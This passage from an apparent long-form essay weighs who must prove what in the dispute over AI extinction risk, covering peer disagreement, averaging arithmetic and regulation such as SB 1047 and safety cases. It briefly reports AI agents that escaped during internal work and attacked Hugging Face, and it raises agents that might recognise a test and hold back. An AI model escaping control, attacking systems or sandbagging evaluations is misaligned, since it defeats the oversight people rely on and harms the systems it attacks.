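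The skeptics in this study were also less dismissive than they appear from their figures. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one of them. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median believer 40%. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work. But the believers' median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics found the early timing of a terrible outcome extraordinary, rather than the outcome itself.

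### When the experts disagree with each other

LeCun could accept that people who depart from expert opinion must justify doing so, and still deny that this rule applies to him. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so he is one of the experts too. Any duty to justify their disagreement would therefore fall on both him and Hinton.

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have roughly the same evidence and the same ability to assess it. The two main views about what peers should do when they disagree are the conciliatory view, on which each should move towards the other's opinion, and the steadfast view, on which at least one of them may be entitled to keep their original opinion.

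Adam Elga defended a strong conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a horse race and name different winners. If each could reasonably favour her own eyes, one of them could watch a hundred races, decide after every disagreement that her friend was wrong, and end up with seemingly strong evidence that she was the better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga argued that this is absurd, and that she should give both answers equal weight unless she already had reason to trust herself more.

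In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagined two diners dividing a bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Neither should stay confident, and neither may say "you must have slipped, because the answer is 43", since that uses the disputed answer as evidence against the person who disputes it. Christensen allowed an exception for absurd answers. If one diner says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can be sure that this answer is wrong.

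People on both sides of the AI dispute treat their opponents like a diner who gives $450 as a share of the restaurant bill. LeCun called Amodei deluded, for instance. But the diners can check that absurd answer against the printed total, which they both accept, while nobody has an equivalent check for claims about human extinction.

Thomas Kelly argued for the steadfast side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), and for a more moderate version in 2010. He thought the conciliatory view leaves out the evidence that the peers began with. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% risk, and two careless readers of it say 20% and 40%. If they split the difference, they arrive at 30%, which is reasonable under the equal-weight rule even though both misread the evidence. Kelly held that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly needn't move as far as someone who hasn't. This seems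 right, but it is hard to apply, because the person who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure. Hinton and LeCun could each sincerely claim to have read it correctly.

Elga's and Kelly's views give nearly the same answer about who owes a justification. On Elga's view, Hinton and LeCun should both revise their opinions, and either of them who refuses must give a reason to think himself the better judge. On Kelly's view, one of them may be entitled to keep his opinion, but he can show this only by producing the evidence. On both views the duty is mutual, and LeCun owes no more than Hinton does. That is a real concession to skeptics, though LeCun still has the duty. It gives less help to a layman who cites him, since the layman must still say why he follows LeCun and not the other two.

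In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of the risk is above 50%. Hinton explained in 2024 that he gives the lower, better-known figure of 10% to 20% because it takes account of other people's opinions. Lewis recommended the same thing when he let Adam argue for 0.8 while conceding 0.6. Anyone who averages Hinton's 10% to 20% with LeCun's near-zero is therefore counting the doubters twice.

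Yudkowsky and Soares think the split among experts should make us more worried. They say that almost everyone on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, and that experts disagree this badly about a machine only when a field is immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a bomb, but AI companies can build more capable systems each year without understanding how they work, so their ignorance doesn't protect us. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring. But the field's immaturity is also a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including theirs, which is one of the most confident.

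Elga recognized a limit to his own equal-weight rule that applies to this dispute. He imagined Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and therefore about many connected moral and factual questions. If Ann sets all of these aside, she has almost no basis for judging whether Beth is as reliable as she is, so she needn't regard Beth as a peer. Besides AI, Pinker and Alexander disagree about what intelligence is and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. Each can deny that the other is his peer without obvious dishonesty, and then neither has to give the other's view equal weight under Elga's rule.

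### How much weight a skeptic must give himself

Where people do accept each other as peers, it is possible to calculate what staying put would commit them to. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% meets a peer who puts it at 10%, and each takes a weighted average of the two figures. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to his or her own view. The ordinary, linear average is

new estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × the other's estimate

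Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a peer puts it at 10%, and each moves to a weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on their own estimate. To end within a factor of five of where they began, the skeptic must stay below 0.5%, which requires 0.1*w* + 10(1 − *w*) < 0.5, so *w* must exceed 9.5/9.9, or about 96%. The peer must stay above 2%, which requires 10*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 2, so *w* must exceed only about 19%.

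The skeptic has to trust himself 24 times as much as he trusts his peer, while she can trust him four times as much as herself and still call the risk serious. This asymmetry comes from the method of averaging, so it is a weaker argument against the skeptic than it looks. A linear average measures movement in percentage points, and the skeptic has allowed himself to move by only 0.4 points, compared with eight for his peer.

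The obvious alternative is to average the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that multiplying the odds by five is the same distance from any starting point. On this scale the skeptic is at −6.91 and his peer at −2.20, 4.71 apart. The skeptic's limit of 0.5% is at −5.29, which is 3.10 from his peer, so he needs a weight of 3.10/4.71, or about 66%, on his own estimate. Her limit of 2% is at −3.89, which is 3.02 from him, so she needs about 64% on hers.

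| Averaging rule | Weight the skeptic needs to stay below 0.5% | Weight the peer needs to stay above 2% | Result if both views count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 19% | 5.05% |
| Log-odds | 66% | 64% | 1.04% |

If we average the log-odds of the two estimates, 10% and 0.1%, the two people have almost the same amount to justify. The better rule for averaging depends on why they disagree. If one of them has the right picture of the danger and an onlooker can't tell which, the onlooker should take the linear average, about 5%. If both are reading the same evidence and each may be off by some multiple, averaging the log-odds makes more sense, because the larger estimate doesn't dominate the result.

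The calculation doesn't depend on the date. In 2015, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.1% and met a peer who put it at 10% would have needed the same 96% or 66%. Skeptics are now more likely to meet such a peer, and the peer is more likely to have a Turing Award.

### Can believers appeal to the experts now?

Skeptics also accuse believers of treating expert opinion inconsistently. Believers said it deserved little trust on this subject when most prominent researchers were unworried, but now that Hinton agrees with them, some cite him as though that settled the matter.

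A believer who once dismissed expert opinion and now cites it is inconsistent, but his inconsistency is not evidence about AI. If a man who has always mocked weather forecasts warns his neighbours that a storm is forecast, they should still bring in the washing. Other people can cite the experts consistently. A layman who was unworried in 2015 and is worried now has kept to one rule if he followed the experts both times.

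Believers can use the argument from expert opinion without accepting it. Yudkowsky could say to a skeptic, "I never thought you should defer to experts, but you did, and by your own rule you now owe an explanation." This is a legitimate way to argue, but it works only on skeptics who did defer to experts. He and Soares still tell readers to assess the arguments for themselves. They cite Hinton and the CAIS statement, but treat the split among experts only as a sign that the field is immature, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought before 2023.

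It is also not a fault to have held a different view earlier. Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to reach an estimate of about 5%, has since written that someone who said 0.1% last year and says 10% today should just say "oops", and that he has had to do so himself. A skeptic who relied too heavily on experts in 2015 and has since reconsidered deserves the same leniency.

Part of the complaint still holds. Believers think that most AI researchers misjudged the danger for years. If they did, their testimony is worth less now as well, unless there is reason to think they have become more reliable. Bengio and Krueger give such a reason when they say that researchers used not to engage with the arguments, but most of the experts Severin Field surveyed in 2025 had never heard of instrumental convergence. Believers therefore have a stronger case when they cite Bengio, who did eventually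 study the arguments, than when they cite the median of a survey.

### The strength of the claim

A better objection to the symmetry argument is that the burden of proof depends on how much a person claims, whichever side he is on and however many people agree with him. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million or at 99% has more to justify than someone who puts it at 3%, because he has left little room for being wrong.

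Carlsmith gives a precise way to work out what an extreme estimate of the risk implies. A rational estimate today must equal the average of the estimates one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If a skeptic sees a 20% chance that he will one day put the risk at 1%, his estimate today must be at least 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. So a skeptic who says 0.1% can give himself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. He is therefore predicting that his estimate will stay roughly the same over the next thirty years, whatever the laboratories release.

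Carlsmith wrote this after watching people become much more worried each time they tried a better model. He argued that if they could have predicted that the next one would frighten them, they should have been frightened already. His own reaction embarrassed him because he had expected language models to improve quickly, and part of him was still surprised when they did.

People who dismiss the warnings will find this test hard to pass, because AI has surprised people so often since 2022. Pinker can reply, without contradicting himself, that being surprised by what a machine can do is different from being surprised by how dangerous it is. But then he must expect to see machines far more capable than today's without becoming much more alarmed.

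The same arithmetic applies to someone who is 99% sure of extinction. He has left 1% for survival, so he can allow at most a 10% chance that anything will ever lower his estimate to 90%. He must therefore think it unlikely that success in controlling AI, or a decade of peaceful coexistence, will ever reassure him that much.

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI as @8teAPi, put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and sees a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050. He argues that no single system can take control of the future because many players compete in AI and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

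That is a respectable argument for a low number, but no argument of this kind can justify zero. New evidence multiplies the starting odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so Narayanan would have to stay at zero even during the catastrophe. He evidently doesn't hold his view that firmly, because in the same conversation he gave 5% as the upper end of his range. If he thinks there is a 2% chance that 5% is right, his estimate is at least 0.1%. Shapira told him that zero fell outside the "sane zone".

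One objection is that a tiny probability is sometimes the obvious starting point. Nobody has to justify assigning a near-zero chance to aliens landing tomorrow, to use Jerry Kaplan's comparison. So to judge whether a probability is a strong claim, we need some idea of what a sensible person would estimate without special evidence, which returns us to the dispute over precedents.

Expert opinion, however, distinguishes AI extinction from an alien landing tomorrow. No large body of astronomers gives such a landing a 10% chance, but about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least that much. Their answers don't prove that the risk is 10%, but they do make one in a million a bold estimate. The symmetry argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The events of 2023 gave people who put the risk near zero more to explain, but added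 very little for those who put it at 2%. They also didn't justify near certainty of doom. Only 26% of the researchers in that survey put the risk at 25% or more, so anyone who puts it at 95% is further from the profession's views than most skeptics are, and has at least as much to explain.

### Does anyone owe a debate?

Alexander's public challenge to Pinker in September 2026 raised the separate question of whether a skeptic has to defend himself in person. Shapira lists the terms as "$5,000 vs. $1,000", and he and the writer Robert Wright spent part of a podcast discussing "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?"

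Pinker has already given reasons for his skepticism, so he hardly owes them now. He gave them in emails with Scott Aaronson and Hanania and in two published replies to Alexander. In March 2023, Marginal Revolution also printed his complaint that fears of extinction were no longer grounded in evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. Alexander thinks these reasons are poor, but that is a different objection from saying that Pinker refused to give any.

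A debate is only one way of delivering reasons, and both men thought it a poor one. Alexander had wanted Pinker on a stage so that he could read Pinker's own sentences back to him and ask "Really?" after each one. (He explained that California law forbids duels.)

Alexander reasonably wanted Pinker to answer for particular things he had written. A public intellectual whose prediction fails owes his readers an acknowledgement, and Pinker gave a partial one when he admitted that he had underestimated language models. But he could do this in print, where he had time to look up what he had said, while on a stage he might have avoided the issue with a joke.

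The best argument for a debate is that an opponent can insist on an answer. In an essay, a writer can skip the objection he finds hardest, and some of Pinker's readers think he did this for years with instrumental convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter method without an audience. It had each participant state the other side's view in a private call, which nobody could do while ignoring that side's main argument. The calls changed few minds, but the three-point swing in Toronto suggests that a public debate would probably not have changed more.

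A general duty to debate would also be impossible to fulfill. After Alexander issued his challenge, podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host the debate, and a prominent skeptic who had to accept every such invitation would have time for nothing else. The symmetry argument doesn't support such a duty either. Before 2023, skeptics asked believers for evidence and the names of real experts but didn't require them to appear on a stage, so believers can't demand that in return.

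Pinker gives no probability, but calling most doom scenarios preposterous is a strong claim even without one. His account of why people believe in them still doesn't cover Bengio, and believers can fairly ask him to explain that case. He could do so in a paragraph, without an opponent or an audience.

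## Who must prove what before governments act?

Even if Pinker fully explained why Bengio changed his mind, governments would still have to decide what to do about AI. A family that thinks a house fire very unlikely may still buy a smoke alarm, because the alarm is cheap and a fire would be terrible. The same family may think a burglary likely and still refuse to brick up the windows. Similarly, someone who puts AI existential risk at 0.5% can support compulsory safety tests, and someone who puts it at 20% can oppose a law that they expect to hamper careful companies without stopping the careless ones.

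The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face prompted a complaint of the second kind. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the incident steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A legislator who expects more such attacks still has to ask whether a particular bill would have prevented this one. For example, requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would not have prevented it.

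So it takes a separate argument to decide who carries the burden in policy.

### Making developers prove safety

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that developers must show a system to be safe throughout its life. A single test before release would not be enough, because companies keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools.

He also gives reasons to distrust developers who say that AI is safe. Their careers, funding and shares depend on building it without obstruction, and he compares them to the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Software companies already make users click "Agree" on contracts that disclaim responsibility for what the product does. If developers, who profit from a system and know it best, don't have to prove that it is safe, outsiders with much less information have to prove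 that it is dangerous.

When a chemical plant explodes, the courts can make the owner or its insurer pay, and that prospect encourages the owner to be careful. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, so the law has to intervene beforehand, through licences, independent tests and the power to halt an activity.

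In aviation, the manufacturer must show that an aircraft is airworthy before it carries passengers. Lawfare describes how the American regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and how other rules govern its maintenance and who may fly it. LeCun is right that engineers made flying safe by testing and fixing aircraft, but they did so under this system.

An aircraft maker knows what it has to prove. Its engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in a storm. AI developers have no agreed test for whether a machine will stay under human control. Yampolskiy himself suspects that complex software may never be safe enough, even in principle. If he is right, no developer could meet the burden of proof he wants to impose, and his rule would amount to a ban. People who support a ban should argue for it openly, because a demand for proof sounds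 much milder.

### Two forms of precaution

The precautionary principle is the usual name for acting before the evidence is complete. Its weak and strong forms place the burden of proof differently.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this principle, a government that wants to restrict AI must still show that the threat is credible and the measure is cost-effective, but it does not have to wait until everyone agrees.

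The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, places the burden of proof on an activity's proponents, rather than the public, when the activity threatens health or the environment. Under this strong form of the precautionary principle, an AI laboratory could not train its next model until it had shown that the model would be safe.

Many skeptics can accept the weak form of the precautionary principle. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) doubted that extinction from AI was a global priority, but they wanted institutions that could deal with new risks, and wrote that this "definitely means applying the precautionary principle".

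The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe protects patients from side effects, but some patients may die without it. A country that refuses nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice one danger and overlook the other.

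Releasing a new AI model and pausing development both carry risks. The model might help someone make a pathogen, while a pause might delay a vaccine or let a less careful developer take the lead. If anyone who proposes something risky must first prove it harmless, then people who want a pause must prove that the pause is harmless, which they can't do.

This defeats the strong principle as a general rule but doesn't affect the weak one. Sunstein also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, if that doesn't mean sacrificing too much. This seems to favour believers, since extinction is worse than a late vaccine, unless a pause could also end in extinction, for instance because a reckless government builds the machine instead. Both options would then have the same worst outcome,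 and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

### Can a government act on a guess?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They begin with political legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A private investor can act on a forecaster's hunch, but a government that stops a company from releasing a model because of a 10% chance of extinction has to be able to tell the company where the 10% came from.

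Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible sources for an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. The first is past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and if it picks a slightly different group, the estimate may change by 20%. There is no such group for extinction by AI. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

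Estimates of risk can also come from theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody can model in this way.

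The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a graph. After months of argument, the two figures still differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is no reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate for a very rare event, because the record shows nothing about accuracy on such events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart under one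 common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

The result depends on that mixture of questions. If both forecasters answered only questions about one-in-a-million events, the error would show up quickly. She would expect about five out of 500 such events to happen, and almost certainly none would. But forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way because nobody has 500 similar events, and the argument depends mainly on that lack of comparable cases.

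Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting. They say they leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on freedom, and "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

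Aryeh Englander, the doctoral student who found it hard to defer to the experts, replied in the essay's comments on AI Snake Oil. He agreed that the forecasts are unreliable, but thought the same problem applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on development are likely to *increase* existential risk, since they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. And if policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, Englander asked, shouldn't they also be helpful when it is high?

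This is a strong reply to the conclusion, though it doesn't answer the objection to the numbers. The appeal to legitimacy is open to a similar reply. A company can reasonably object when the state restricts it because of a danger that may be imaginary, but its neighbours can also reasonably object when the state lets it expose them to a danger that may be real, since they haven't agreed to this either. The belief that AI is safe is also controversial, so a principle that protects people from controversial beliefs has to protect them from that one too.

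Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also disputes the objection to the numbers, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique and distant events can be useful to policymakers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that "hard to predict" does not mean "impossible to prepare for". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about preparing but object to preparations that coerce people.

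*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification must be. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The paper favors investing instead in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could check orders for synthetic DNA, for example, and help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. Both would be useful whether or not an AI was behind the next attack.

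They compare this with attempts to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If a restriction gains only a few months, they argue, governments should use the time to strengthen their defences. To gain more time, a government would have to control what people may publish and release.

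This argument is persuasive about criminals who misuse AI, the essay's subject, but less so about machines that escape human control. Better-defended hospitals may not hold out for long against a machine that outthinks their defenders.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that AI can become more capable without becoming more dangerous as long as people oversee enough points in the process. That could change if AI improved itself in a closed loop, without people. He called this loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than the amount of computing power or superintelligence itself. His argument doesn't depend on a probability of extinction. But no closed loop has yet done any harm, so a law against one would be precautionary by his own definition, which puts him closer to the believers on this point than the 2024 essay suggests.

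### When is delay worth its cost?

The case for a pause depends partly on the probability of catastrophe and partly on other assumptions. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that a one-year pause would certainly prevent it. Suppose also that better AI would prevent one death in twenty, and that the pause would delay this benefit by a year. About 60 million people die each year, so three million people would die during the delay whom better AI would have saved.

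| Deaths | A catastrophe is coming | No catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for a year | 3 million | 3 million |
| Carry on | 8 billion | None |

If *p* is the probability that a catastrophe is coming, carrying on means *p* × 8 billion expected deaths. The pause is better when this exceeds three million, which happens when *p* is above 0.0375% (3 million ÷ 8 billion), or about one chance in 2,700. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of eleven skeptics and eleven believers ended at 0.12%, about three times as high, so on these figures even that skeptic should want the pause.

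However, it is very generous to assume that a pause would certainly work. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much difference a measure would make, which the probability of doom does not tell them. Let *D* be the number of lives that the delay costs, *L* the number that a catastrophe would cost, and *e* the share of the risk that the delay removes. Delay is then worthwhile when

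*p* > *D* / (*e* × *L*)

The next table keeps *L* at eight billion and changes the other two inputs.

| Length of delay | Deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to delay | Share of risk removed | Delay is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 20 | 3 million | All | 0.04% |
| 1 year | 1 in 20 | 3 million | A tenth | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 1 in 20 | 30 million | A tenth | 4% |
| 10 years | 1 in 2 | 300 million | A tenth | 38% |

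The typical superforecaster of 2022, whose estimate was 0.38%, would be almost exactly undecided in the second case. In the last case, someone who shared Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% should oppose the delay. The required probability rises a thousandfold from the first row to the last, even though people's estimates of the danger from AI stay the same.

Believers and skeptics dispute all of these inputs. A decade is a realistic length to consider, since Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so". But its supporters deny that people would have to go without the benefits in the meantime. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), they expect the economy to roughly double every year even under the slowdown. If so, the last two rows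 greatly overstate the losses from a slowdown. Someone who doubts that AI can produce such growth will doubt this reassurance too, but should also expect to lose less by waiting.

Delay might even make things worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *e* is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify the restrictions.

The size of the loss matters as much. Some believers count everyone who would otherwise be born. If future people outnumbered those alive now by a thousand to one, every threshold in the table would fall about a thousandfold, and even the most expensive delay would be worthwhile at 0.04%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely it is that he exists, because the reward is infinite. If a method leads to the same policy at almost any probability,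 the evidence becomes irrelevant, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the method.

They could fairly say that the table only adds more guesses to a guess. But a government that lets AI development continue is also making a choice, and the table at least shows which assumptions would make it sensible. An official who accepts a 1% risk and opposes a one-year pause must think the pause would barely reduce the risk or would have serious drawbacks, and people can ask which.

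Some lawyers would postpone the choice. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, argues that governments this uncertain should concentrate on keeping their options open. The related essay *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting, but that delay has its own risks. Keeping options open could mean hiring experts and collecting information, so that a government could act quickly if it had to. These measures cost little compared with a pause, so they are worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster.

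### Where the rules put the burden

California came close to putting a substantial burden on developers in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. The bill required much less than Yampolskiy asks, because developers could have complied without proving that their models were safe.

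Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. LeCun thought it rested on an illusion of existential risk. Ng objected that it regulated a technology instead of its uses, and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If the risk is real, LeCun's objection fails but Ng's could still be right, although it applies better to motors than to machines that choose some of their own actions.

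Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he thought that a law based on the cost and size of models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

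Illinois's SB 315 adds required audits, so a developer can't simply vouch for itself. But an audit doesn't necessarily require anyone to prove that a system is safe. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan can pass a company whose plan is poor.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed two years after Newsom's veto, imposes no legal burden. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. Common Dreams gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and calls it tantamount to no regulation because it is voluntary and nonbinding. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that the accord also called on the laboratories to let evaluators work inside their companies, and allowed the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. Such an agreement could be useful, since each laboratory says it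 fears being the only one to slow down.

The same month, OpenAI called for a much stricter requirement, that developers produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the aftermath of the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. A laboratory might claim, for example, that its agents cannot reach the internet during training. It would then have to give evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, and state its assumptions, such as that the agents had not recognised the test and held back.

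This comes closest to Yampolskiy's demand, because work stops until the developer makes the case. It also applies early enough to matter, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal work, which a rule about public releases would not have covered. OpenAI's position has changed less than it may seem, because when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it said such rules should be national.

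A safety case is only as demanding as the person who judges it, so if OpenAI approves its own, it has to convince only itself. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Somebody would still have to decide how high to set those bars. An oil company can estimate how often a valve fails, but a laboratory that had to show a risk of extinction below one in a million would have no past cases or theory from which to derive the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would therefore apply to claims that the risk is low as well.

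After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #179 Part 2* as a 15-page response to models that escape their guardrails. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already under discussion. In October, a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz judged it in *AI #191* to be similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. In late November, Mother Jones still described requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress.

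Until such requirements exist, the burden of proof in the United States falls mostly on people who want restrictions, while the companies hold much of the evidence those people would need. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish the details it gave about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has promised six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and compares such evaluators to bank examiners. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can end the access whenever it chooses.

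Courts have long distinguished the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. A government could likewise require the laboratories to hand over their test results and incident reports, while accepting that it must prove the danger before it stops anyone from training a model. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently support this approach, since they favour transparency and audits. Disclosure would also cost the companies far less than a pause.
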